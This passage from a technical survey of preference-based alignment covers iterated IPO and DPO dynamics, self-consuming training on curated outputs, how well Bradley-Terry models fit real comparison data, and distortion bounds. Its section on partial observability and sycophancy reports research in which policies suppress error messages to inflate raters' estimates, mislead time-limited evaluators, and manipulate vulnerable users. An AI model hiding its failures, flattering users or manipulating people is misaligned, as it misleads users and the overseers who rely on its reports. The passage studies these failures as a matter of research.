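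π_{t+1}(y) proportional to π_t(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · e^((Pμ_t)(y)/β), with μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π₀

At a fixed point with α below 1, the powers of π combine to give

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · e^((Pμ)(y)/(β(1−α)))

Refreshing the reference policy therefore has the same effect on the fixed point as lowering the penalty weight from β to β(1 − α). With α = 1 the penalty disappears from the fixed-point condition. If λ is also 1, the update is the plain self-play rule from the previous section with a step size of 1/β.

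The example with the 100 annotators uses β = 0.1, λ = 1 and a uniform starting policy. The first round produces the same policy as offline IPO with uniform comparisons. That policy answers C only 4% of the time, so in the second round A's win rate is 0.537 and B's is 0.503. The table gives the probabilities of A, B and C after each round.

| Round | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26, 0.71, 0.04 | 0.26, 0.71, 0.04 | 0.26, 0.71, 0.04 |
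| 2 | 0.58, 0.41, 0.01 | 0.46, 0.54, 0.004 | 0.34, 0.66, 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.57, 0.37, 0.06 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.003 | 0.46, 0.54, 0.00005 |
| 4 | 0.53, 0.41, 0.06 | 0.66, 0.33, 0.005 | 0.58, 0.42, 0.000003 |
| Limit | 0.54, 0.41, 0.05 | 0.69, 0.30, 0.02 | 1, 0, 0 |

With α = 1, the on-policy share λ determines which response the policy converges to. If π₀ is uniform, the share of C among the sampled responses falls to (1 − λ)/3 as the policy stops answering C. A has a higher win rate than B only when that share is below one ninth. The policy therefore ends up always answering A if λ is above two thirds and always B if λ is below it, although no annotator's preferences have changed.

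### Oscillation

Suppose three responses form a symmetric cycle, in which each beats the next with probability ½ + a. With uniform π_ref and π₀, the uniform policy is a fixed point. Chen and colleagues prove that it is unstable, and that nearby policies oscillate around it without converging, if

α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1

Each round keeps a fraction α of the policy's deviation from uniform and adds a push of relative size aλ/(√3 · β) at right angles to it. The push is at right angles because the response that gains probability is the one that beats whichever response is currently too common. By Pythagoras' theorem, each round therefore multiplies the squared length of the deviation by α² + a²λ²/(3β²).

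With 60–40 majorities (a = 0.1), β = 0.05, λ = 1 and α = 0, the left-hand side is 1.33. In a simulation with these settings, each response's probability eventually swings between about 10% and 60%. Raising β to 0.1 lowers the left-hand side to 0.33, so the loop is stable.

Chen and colleagues recommend refreshing the reference policy less to stabilize training. That advice is right for a fixed β, but developers who want a particular fixed point should also consider refreshing more and raising β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the effective penalty β(1 − α) is still 0.05, but the left-hand side is only 0.58. Partial refreshing here takes smaller steps toward the same regularized equilibrium.

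For preferences of any kind, they prove that the loop converges to a unique fixed point from every starting policy if

α + (λ/(2β)) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1

where ‖P − ½‖ is the largest singular value of the matrix of preferences minus one half. This condition is much stricter than necessary. For the 100 annotators the singular value is 0.46, so the theorem requires β above 0.23 when α = 0 and λ = 1, but the loop in the table converges at 0.1. The version that depends only on the number of responses would require β above 250 for 1,001 responses.

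### Entropy collapse

When preferences have no cycles, the policy can instead converge to always giving the top response, with its entropy falling to zero. Chen and colleagues show this for α = 1, assuming strong transitivity (the condition under which IPO preserves the order of the responses for every μ) and that each response does strictly better than the next against at least one opponent.

For example, if 70% of annotators prefer one of two responses, its win rate against any opponent is 0.20 higher than the other's, so each round adds 0.20/β to its log-odds. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, one round of IPO gives the preferred response a probability of 55%. With α = 1, that probability reaches 99% after 23 rounds. With α = 0.9, the log-odds level off at 2, a probability of 88%.

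When α is below 1, the ratio of two responses' probabilities stays within a factor of e^(1/(β(1−α))) of its reference value in the long run. The policy can't collapse completely, but it can come very close if β(1 − α) is small.

Chen and colleagues list on-policy sampling among the causes of collapse, and their bound on the top response's probability contains the factor λ/(β(1 − α)). The λ seems to be an error, because the recursion in their proof omits the off-policy responses, which also favor the top response. Even without on-policy sampling (λ = 0), when α = 1 every round adds a fixed amount to the top response's log-odds, and the policy collapses. Repeated refreshing is therefore enough to cause collapse, though on-policy sampling can speed it up by separating good responses more sharply.

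The 100 annotators violate strong transitivity, yet the table shows the same collapse at α = 1.

### The same loop with DPO

DPO also collapses under strong transitivity when α = 1. For the symmetric cycle, its condition for instability is

α² + 16a²λ²/(3β²) ≥ 1

The factor of 16 appears because the log-odds of a nearly even preference change four times as fast as the preference itself, which makes DPO's push four times as large. With α = 0, λ = 1 and 60–40 majorities, IPO is stable for β above 0.06, while DPO requires β above 0.23. The general stability guarantee for DPO is too weak to be useful. With three responses, a uniform π₀, λ = 0.5 and α = 0, it requires β above 72.

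Chen and colleagues tested both loops on HelpSteer, a dataset from Nvidia in which people score responses on attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses, they chose an attribute at random and converted the difference in scores into a preference probability, which gave them a preference matrix for each prompt. They kept only the 118 matrices with cycles and the 4,924 that were strongly transitive.

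Over 3,000 rounds of IPO, raising α or lowering β increased oscillation on the cyclic matrices and reduced the final entropy on the transitive ones. One cyclic example kept oscillating at α = 0.45 and β = 0.0625. The same patterns appeared in example matrices estimated from only five simulated comparisons per pair. These simulations support the theory for realistic score differences, but they update lists of four probabilities rather than language models. The cycles also came from the random choice of attributes, so the figure of 118 doesn't estimate how often people's preferences are cyclic. The main experiments held λ at 0.5 and varied only α and β, so they don't isolate the effect of on-policy sampling.

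### Training only on the outputs people choose

A similar loop can form without any preference algorithm. People generate several images or texts and publish the one they like, and developers later train new models on what they find online. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of JourneyDB, a dataset of images that users of the image generator Midjourney picked from sets of four.

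In their model, a user sees K outputs from the current model and picks each with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. The next model learns to imitate the chosen outputs. It never sees the rejected ones, and training has no explicit reward or KL penalty. As K grows, the result approaches

p_{t+1}(y) proportional to p_t(y) · e^(r(y))

After t rounds, the model is therefore the RLHF optimum for penalty weight β = 1/t, with the initial model as the reference policy. For any K of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round raises the average of e^r by at least

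((K − 1)/K) · (variance of e^r) / (maximum of e^r)

The average reward keeps rising until the variance of the reward is zero. If the initial model gives the highest-reward outputs positive probability, the model converges to producing only those outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Its outputs therefore remain varied only if several tie exactly for the highest reward.

The theorem assumes a single reward. If one of the 100 annotators, chosen at random, picks between two samples in each round, the next probability of y is instead 2 · p_t(y) · (Pp_t)(y). If the model starts out uniform, B leads at first. As C disappears, A gains on B, overtakes it in the seventh round and reaches a probability above 99% after about 50 rounds.

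Ferbach and colleagues tested the retraining loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500 chosen by a simulated user. When the reward favored airplanes, the model produced almost only airplanes after ten rounds. When the reward was a classifier's confidence in whichever class it predicted, the class proportions still became increasingly unequal, so a reward can reduce diversity even if it doesn't favor any particular class.

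Mixing in real data limits the loss. If a fraction q of the training data is curated output and the rest comes from a fixed reference distribution, every output keeps at least 1 − q of its reference probability. For the 100 annotators, with K = 2, q = ½ and a uniform reference, the probabilities settle at 0.36 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.24 for C. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with classifier confidence, training on a mixture with one third curated images kept the classes roughly balanced, and the average reward still rose. But in similar experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data did not prevent malicious users from steering the model away from ordinary users' preferences.

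People's preferences may also change as they see more of a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) assumes that preferences drift toward the average features of that output. Without reference data, a model that always gives the same output is an equilibrium, whatever the output, because users come to prefer it. An output with distinct features and a large enough initial advantage takes over permanently. The model then satisfies its users' preferences perfectly, but a different starting point could have led to a different output and different preferences.

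Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the loop converges to a single equilibrium from any starting point. They show that one round of curation can magnify a difference between two models by a factor of at most 2e^(2κ) · (2 + e^(2κ)), where κ is the choice sharpness. At κ = 1 this bound is about 139, so an argument based on it covers only loops in which curated outputs make up less than 1% of the training data.

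## How far real comparison data depart from the assumptions

Comparison data can depart from an algorithm's assumptions in two ways. There may be no set of scores that reproduces the annotators' choices, or the choices may differ from what people want, which can happen even when scores reproduce them perfectly. General preference models and preference games address only the first problem.

### Majority directions and exact probabilities

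Scores can match preferences in a weak sense or a strong one. In the weak sense, the response that a majority prefers in each pair has the higher score. Liu and colleagues proved that, if no pair is tied, such scores exist exactly when there are no majority cycles. The Bradley-Terry model requires the strong sense, in which the score differences also give the right probabilities. For the 100 annotators, any scores in the order A, B, C match in the weak sense, but the triangle-curl calculation showed that none match in the strong sense.

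Preferences without ties or cycles always have a Condorcet winner. The converse fails, because one response can beat all the others while those others form a cycle. Liu and colleagues showed that a cycle of more than three responses implies a cycle among three, so researchers can look for cycles by checking triples.

### Why theory predicts cycles

The section on Nash equilibria described Liu and colleagues' result that Condorcet winners become rare as responses multiply. Under the same model of annotators, called the Luce model, which gives each response a fixed weight, cycles become almost certain. If a panel has at least three annotators and the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability of at least one majority cycle among n responses is at least

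1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂ · n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that don't depend on n. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models almost certainly can't capture human preferences when there are many possible responses.

However, the existence of a cycle is only weak evidence that scores fit badly. A set of 100 responses contains 161,700 triples, so even if only 2.5% of them were cyclic, there would be about 4,000 cycles. The share of triples that are cyclic is a better measure of how badly scores fit.

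The premise is a bigger problem, because under the Luce model the cycles come only from small panels, and the full population fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose three responses have weights of 4, 2 and 1. The population prefers the first to the second and the second to the third by two to one, and the first to the third by four to one. About 2.5% of randomly chosen three-person panels would still have a majority cycle, but with 101 people on each panel, fewer than one in a million would. Dong and colleagues describe the theorem as a result about growing pools of annotators, but it concerns a growing number of responses. When the weights differ, adding annotators makes cycles less likely.

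If the theorem's premise is true, a reward model that removes the cycles does what developers want. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in another calculation by considering the population directly. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and if every division of a population among those rankings is equally likely, about 6% of divisions produce a cycle. But real opinions may not resemble a random division, so how often cycles occur is an empirical question.

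### Elections and polls

Voting records are the largest source of complete rankings. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 99.6% of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, 98.7% of 1,070 in Scotland and 73.6% of 22,309 online polls. Small polls produce more ties and noisier majorities, which may explain part of the difference.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a wider range of data, including sports results and rankings of cities. Of its elections, 86% had a Condorcet winner. Another 8% had a candidate that lost to no one but tied with at least one other, which leaves 6% with no unbeaten candidate. The share with a Condorcet winner varies greatly by subject and was only 37% for the city rankings.

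The Borda count picked the Condorcet winner in 88% of the elections that had one. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for every pair ranks candidates in Borda order, so it would have put someone else first in the other 12%, or about 10% of all the elections. In these data, the conflict between A and B in the running example is more common than having no unbeaten candidate. Elections have few candidates, though, while a prompt has an enormous number of possible responses, many of them nearly identical.

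### Human comparisons of text

To find a cycle among three responses to one prompt, researchers need many independent labels for each pair. Suppose a population prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each by 60 to 40. If five random annotators label each pair, their majority matches the population's preference on a given pair 68% of the time, and about 22% of such triples will appear cyclic although none are. With 101 annotators per pair, about 2% will still appear cyclic.

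*Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few datasets keep several annotators' separate labels for the same comparison. One exception is MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two experts. In the PRISM dataset, by contrast, no two people rate the same item.

Datasets with repeated labels show how often people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators had clearly opposed preferences for 24% of the examples in HelpSteer2, a dataset of scored responses, after setting aside cases where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. But disagreement alone doesn't contradict the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts it whenever two scores are close. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, which is the rate we would see if every pair of responses split them 84 to 16. Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce such splits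 whenever the pairs have no responses in common.

More is known about comparisons of whole models. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors submit a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Xing analyzed 15,001 decisive votes between 32 models and found that 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Sampling noise alone would produce a cyclic share of 2.5% on average, and would produce one as high as 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The departure is therefore probably real but small. After correcting for noise, the best-fitting scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison. For the 100 annotators in the running example, the cyclic share is 33% and the loss is 0.10 bits, nearly 80 times as large.

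Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used a much larger set of 1.8 million Arena votes and found where some of the misfit comes from. They multiplied each score difference by a factor k that depends on how closely two models are related:

log-odds of i over j = k(i, j) · (r(i) − r(j))

With k set to 1 for unrelated models, it was estimated at 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models. One explanation is that near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so the few remaining differences decide the vote. Xing's theory that annotators overlook subtle differences would instead predict that votes between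 similar models are closer to even.

Because k is always positive, the model with the higher score still wins a majority, so this departure makes the Bradley-Terry probabilities wrong without creating cycles. Bakshi and colleagues also fitted a general preference model, which gives each language model several numbers instead of one and can represent cycles. This model reduced the loss on held-out votes by at most 0.0002, from about 1.05, and did worse than Bradley-Terry on pairs of language models missing from the training data. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds four sets of 216 to 363 cyclic examples by switching the criterion from pair to pair until a cycle appears, then tests a general preference model on them. Because the cycles were constructed this way, the tests can show that the model can represent cycles, but not that cycles are common.

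The Arena results average over prompts and voters. Averaging can hide departures that cancel out, and can create departures by mixing groups that are each consistent. Bakshi and colleagues saw signs of the second effect when they asked language-model judges to choose among three answers. Adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mainly from that answer, which violates the assumption behind scores. The shift in log-odds was 0.10 when they pooled all prompts, but 0.03, and not clearly different from zero, when they compared choices within each prompt.

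A reward model scores responses to a single prompt, so the Arena findings may not apply to it. If they do, the effect could matter, because preference datasets often pair two samples from the same policy, and such samples are near-copies. In a dataset of human judgments of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues estimated a k of 1.17 for these pairs, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone.

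### Language models as judges

When a language model supplies the labels, researchers can cheaply compare every pair for the same prompt. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, and Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, measured how often judges' choices among three answers were inconsistent:

| Judge | Inconsistent triples | Source |
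|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |

A judge choosing at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to chance. Newer judges may be more consistent. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) and concluded that inconsistency is common and worse in weaker judges.

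Inconsistent judgments have several possible causes. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three answers came from models of similar quality, and that a bias toward answers in a particular position explained part of the inconsistency. *ELSPR* (2025) points to near-equal answers and conflicting criteria. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model may switch between several rankings, each consistent on its own, so that its choices resemble those of a population whose members disagree.

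Cycles on individual prompts also tend to disappear in averages. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts, they found no majority cycles among 20 models. But a policy gives a separate response to each prompt, so the relevant cycles for a preference game are those on individual prompts. If a judge produces a cycle on 5% of triples, an algorithm that finds the equilibrium will randomize among some responses only because of the judge's errors.

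A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. Pokharel and colleagues point out that counting cycles can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. It can't detect consistent bias in human annotators either.

### When raters see only part of the result

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF converges to when raters can't see everything a model did. Raters estimate how good each result is from what they can see, and choose according to those estimates. With unlimited data and perfect optimization, the policy maximizes the average estimate instead of the average true value.

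Suppose that an assistant has to install a program, and the rater sees only the log of its work. An ordinary installation succeeds half the time, and the log shows whether it did. The assistant can also suppress error messages. This lowers the success rate to 40% and leaves the log empty either way, but raters believe that an empty log means success with probability 0.9. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the averages are:

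| | True value | Raters' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary installation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Errors suppressed | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The policy that maximizes the learned reward suppresses the errors. Lang and colleagues proved that some failure of this kind is unavoidable whenever the policy that looks best is not the policy that is best. For any result,

raters' estimate = true value + overestimation − underestimation

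The policy that looks best to raters has a lower average true value than the truly best policy, but raters' average estimate of its value is at least as high. It must therefore lead raters to overestimate its results more, or underestimate them less, than the truly best policy does. Lang and colleagues call the first behavior deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. In overjustification, the model performs worse in order to make its good work more visible, for example by filling the log with unnecessary detail. Neither definition requires the model to intend to deceive anyone.

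The comparisons would not reveal the problem. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, scores of 1 for a log that shows success, 0.9 for an empty log and 0 for a log with errors fit the data exactly, so there are no cycles and the triangle-curl is zero. A preference game doesn't help either, because with a choice sharpness κ of 1, suppressing errors beats an ordinary installation in 59% of comparisons. A perfect game solver would therefore find the policy that always suppresses errors.

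Developers could instead model what the raters saw and believed. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the raters' true values, but in other realistic cases different values would produce the same choices, so developers could not identify the true ones however much data they collected.

Raters can also overlook something in plain view. Xing models this by multiplying the true difference between two responses by the rater's attention to it. If the true difference and attention are both 1, identifying the better response with 95% reliability takes at least 4 labels. If attention falls to 0.1, it takes at least 325. Xing also allows for habits such as a liking for familiar formats. A habit that adds a fixed bonus to each response fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and the reward model will learn it as if it were quality.

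*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which human evaluators had limited time to judge models' answers. After RLHF, the models became better at convincing evaluators that the answers were right, but not at answering correctly. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems.

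### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Raters may reward it even when they see the whole response.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed Anthropic's comparison data and found that annotators were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views, with other features held constant. The paper also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on common misconceptions. A sycophantic answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Truthful answers that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than sycophantic ones, but for the most difficult misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher about 45% of the time.

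In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated evaluations and in trials with a small group of users, although some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. Because several changes were released together, we can't tell from this episode how much the user ratings contributed. Still, a model can win users' approval in a trial and have a problem serious enough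 to justify withdrawing it.

Later experiments support the concern about user ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 1,604 people discussed personal conflicts with an AI model or read its advice. Those who received sycophantic responses became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest.

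None of the algorithms in the earlier sections can detect that a majority of annotators chose wrongly, so all of them pass such a bias on, though they amplify it to different degrees. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, and the reference policy gives both equally often. At β = 0.1, RLHF and DPO converge to a policy that gives the flattering answer 98% of the time, while the regularized preference game converges to one that does so 73% of the time.

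### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences would be the wrong target even without such mistakes. People construct preferences from their values, in a particular context and for particular reasons. A comparison records the choice but not the reasons. Two annotators may prefer the same response, one because it is kind and the other because it is short, and a model trained on their choices could generalize toward kindness or toward brevity.

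Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that people can't always rank their options. Someone may be unable to say whether a career in medicine or music would be better, yet not consider the two equally good. If they were equal, a small increase in the doctor's salary would settle the matter, but it often doesn't. An annotator who is forced to choose between two responses in such a case records a preference even if they have none. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards appropriate to their role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

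One reply is that the proper target is what the economist John Harsanyi called people's true preferences, meaning those they would have with all the relevant facts and careful reasoning, rather than the manifest preferences shown in their choices. On this view, sycophancy and hidden errors are reasons to give raters more information and time, not reasons to reject preferences as a target. This answers the objection about mistakes better than the one about incomparable options, which people may be unable to rank even with more information. Developers also have to guess what better-informed raters would choose.

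Another reply is that someone still has to judge whether a response meets the standard for a good assistant, and comparing two responses under a written criterion is a reasonable way to do so. The InstructGPT contractors already worked from written instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept this, since they object to treating preferences as the goal, and comparisons can still serve as evidence about whether a model meets a standard.

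A defender of preferences can also object that a developer who overrides people's choices in the name of their values may impose its own values instead. Negotiated standards are meant to prevent this, but the negotiators will also disagree and will need some way to combine their views.

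## Which target serves people who disagree

Comparisons can't settle which target is best for the 100 annotators, because they record which response each annotator prefers but not by how much. Two very different sets of utilities would produce the same rankings:

| Annotators | Ranking | Utilities in the first case | Utilities in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | A, B, C | 1, 0.9, 0 | 1, 0.1, 0 |
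| 40 | B, C, A | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| 5 | C, B, A | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.2, 0.1, 0 |

In the first case, the average utility is 0.55 for A, 0.94 for B and 0.41 for C. The 55 annotators who rank A first like B almost as much, so B is the best choice. In the second case, the averages are 0.55, 0.14 and 0.05. The 55 care a lot about getting A and the other 45 care little about any of the responses, so A is best. The Nash policy always answers A, and RLHF with a weak KL penalty nearly always answers B, which has the highest Borda score. Each is therefore right in only one of the cases. No algorithm can be right in both, even with complete rankings, because both cases would produce the same data.

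The data contain more information if annotators sometimes pick the response they like less, and do so more often when the two responses are close in utility. Suppose an annotator prefers i to j with probability σ(κ · (u(i) − u(j))), where u is that annotator's utility and κ is the choice sharpness, and let κ = 5. In the first case, the 55 annotators now choose A over B only 62% of the time, while the other 45 almost always choose B, so B wins 65% of its comparisons with A. In the second case, A wins 67%. The Nash policy and the Borda score then both pick the better response in each case.

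This doesn't always work. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that win rates identify the response with the higher average utility only if the probability of choosing it is linear in the difference in utility, and the logistic function isn't linear.

### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* calculates how much average utility this can lose. It assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each annotator chooses by the formula above. An algorithm's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility, in the worst case over all such populations and given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 would mean that the trained policy always achieves the best average utility.

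If each annotator contributes one comparison, no algorithm can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

for every number of responses. This is close to κ/2 when κ is large, and 2.53 at κ = 5.

The proof constructs a population whose choices don't reveal which response is best. At κ = 5, suppose that about 20% of annotators give one special response a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The remaining 80% give the special response 0 and all the others 0.1. The special response then has an average utility of 0.20, and every other response has 0.08. But when annotators compare the special response with another, the minority's strong preference and the majority's mild one cancel out, so the special response wins half the time. Every other pair is also tied. An algorithm therefore can't identify the special response, and if there are many responses, it will almost certainly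 choose one with about 2.5 times less average utility. The cancellation occurs because a utility difference of 1 is ten times as large as a difference of 0.1 but moves the choice probability only about four times as far from one half. Replacing 0.1 with ever smaller values gives the exact bound.

Nash learning matches this bound. Write U for average utility. For any two policies x and y,

P(x over y) − ½ ≤ κ · [U(x)/4 − ℓ · U(y)], where ℓ = (σ(κ) − ½)/κ

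Here ¼ is the slope of the logistic function at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and κ. Let x be the Nash policy and y the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every other policy, so the left side is at least zero. Therefore U(y)/U(x) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which matches the lower bound.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that the Nash objective optimizes against an adversarial opponent, and that this pessimism may not suit training generative models. The proof gives a reason for the pessimism. Developers don't know which policy has the highest average utility, but a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every rival also does so against that one.

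### Why RLHF has a weaker guarantee

Without a KL constraint, RLHF converges to the response with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is at most the square of the bound above, or 6.4 at κ = 5. For large κ, the distortion is at least about κ, which is twice the figure for Nash learning. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF if the policy can represent any distribution.

A KL constraint can make RLHF much worse, even compared only with policies that stay equally close to the reference policy. Consider three new responses, X, Y and Z, with κ = 5. For 97% of annotators, Z is worth 1, X is worth 0.2 and Y is worth 0. For the other 3%, Y is worth 1, and X and Z are worth 0. Suppose 99% of the responses annotators see are Z. Almost every informative comparison is then against Z. Y beats Z 3.6% of the time and X beats Z 3.2% of the time, so the fitted reward ranks Y above X, although X would win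 71% of direct comparisons between them.

The ranking of X and Y wouldn't matter if the policy could answer Z. But if the reference policy gives X and Y equally often and Z so rarely that the KL constraint rules it out, RLHF shifts toward Y. The average utility is then 0.03, when it could have been 0.19. In examples like this, the ratio of the achievable utility to the actual utility can grow exponentially with κ. If developers select pairs so that the two responses aren't independent, the ratio has no upper limit at any κ.

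Nash learning's guarantee holds in all these settings. When κ = 5 and a KL penalty replaces the constraint, its policy achieves at least 1/2.53 of the best average utility possible at the same or lower KL divergence.

These results are weaker evidence against RLHF than they may seem, because the exponential example needs comparisons drawn from a very different distribution than the reference policy. When developers sample both responses from the reference policy itself, the only known lower bound is the one without a KL constraint, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* leaves the true distortion open.

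### What a worst-case ratio leaves out

A bound of 2.53 describes a population built to make every comparison uninformative, so it is not a forecast that developers will lose 60% of the achievable utility. An algorithm with a worse bound can still do better on a particular population, as RLHF does in the first case at the start of this section.

The bound also depends heavily on κ, which developers don't know. *Distortion of AI Alignment* suggests that if people choose the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time, κ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. As people become more consistent, the bound grows without limit, because their errors no longer reveal how strongly they feel. It therefore gives no guarantee for annotators with fixed rankings, like the 100 in the running example.

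Ratios depend on where the utility scale starts, too. In the second case, always answering B has a ratio of 0.55/0.14, or 3.9. If we added 1 to every utility, no one's choices would change, but the ratio would fall to 1.4. Fixing the scale between 0 and 1 also assumes that we can compare one person's utilities with another's.

Finally, an average can hide unequal treatment. The survey by Halpern and colleagues compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Their averages are equal, but the product of the utilities, called Nash welfare, is higher for the first. With one comparison per annotator, developers can't distinguish a population of indifferent people from one split between two strong opposing preferences.

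Two comparisons per annotator can distinguish an indifferent population from a divided one. If everyone is indifferent, one of a person's answers doesn't help predict the other, whereas in a divided population the two are related. The survey cites proofs that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator identify the whole distribution of annotator types. Developers could then optimize average utility, Nash welfare or any other such criterion. Response times may also indicate how strongly people feel.

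### Guarantees for each group

The guarantee for Nash learning applies to the population as a whole, but a subgroup can do much worse. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) considers a system that knows something about each user, such as their settings or custom instructions, and can use different policies for different users.

Training a separate policy for each group fails when groups overlap, because a user can belong to several groups but receives only one response. Training one for every combination of memberships could require 2^K policies for K groups. The algorithm Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) keeps one policy per group and mixes the policies of all the groups a user belongs to. Each comparison updates every group that contains the annotator. As the number of comparisons grows, GLHF matches the optimal distortion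 bound for all groups at once, where each group's distortion is measured against the best fixed policy for that group. The data it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members agree. With unlimited data and κ = 5, the loss relative to the group's best fixed policy is at most 1.53 times the difference between the average utility under that policy and the average if every member received their own favorite response. In the first case, if the 45 annotators who rank A last form a group, their favorites would give them an average of 1 and B gives them 0.99, so the theorem guarantees at least 0.97. If all the members share a favorite and the KL constraint allows the policy to give it every time, the distortion approaches 1.

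Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. They generated one comparison per person from the ratings and measured utility with other people's ratings. In the worst-served group, the ratio of the best fixed policy's utility to the trained policy's averaged 1.08 for GLHF and 1.28 for Nash learning. These comparisons followed the ratings exactly, so the theoretical bound was infinite. At κ = 4, the bound is 2.07 and GLHF's ratio was 1.09.

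Typical losses can therefore be far below the worst case. But in this experiment, all policies had to stay within a KL divergence of 0.5 from a uniform choice among the coffees, which kept the ratios close to 1. Serving the coffees uniformly at random gave a ratio of 1.12, which was better for the worst-served group than Nash learning. The team also chose the groups by judgment after looking at part of the data. In a second study, a language model playing different personas rated six answers to a question about why the sky is blue. The ratios were 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for a uniform choice.

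Both algorithms choose among a short list of responses. GLHF also returns the average of all the policies from training, so applying it to a language model would raise the same difficulties as the average-iterate guarantees for preference games. Someone also has to define the groups in advance.

### Representing the range of opinion

Another possible target reproduces disagreement instead of resolving it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward function with a weighted collection. The collection is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward functions that favor the first response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. Developers train a policy on each reward function. They can then show users several policies' answers, let each user pick a policy, or draw one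 at random according to the weights.

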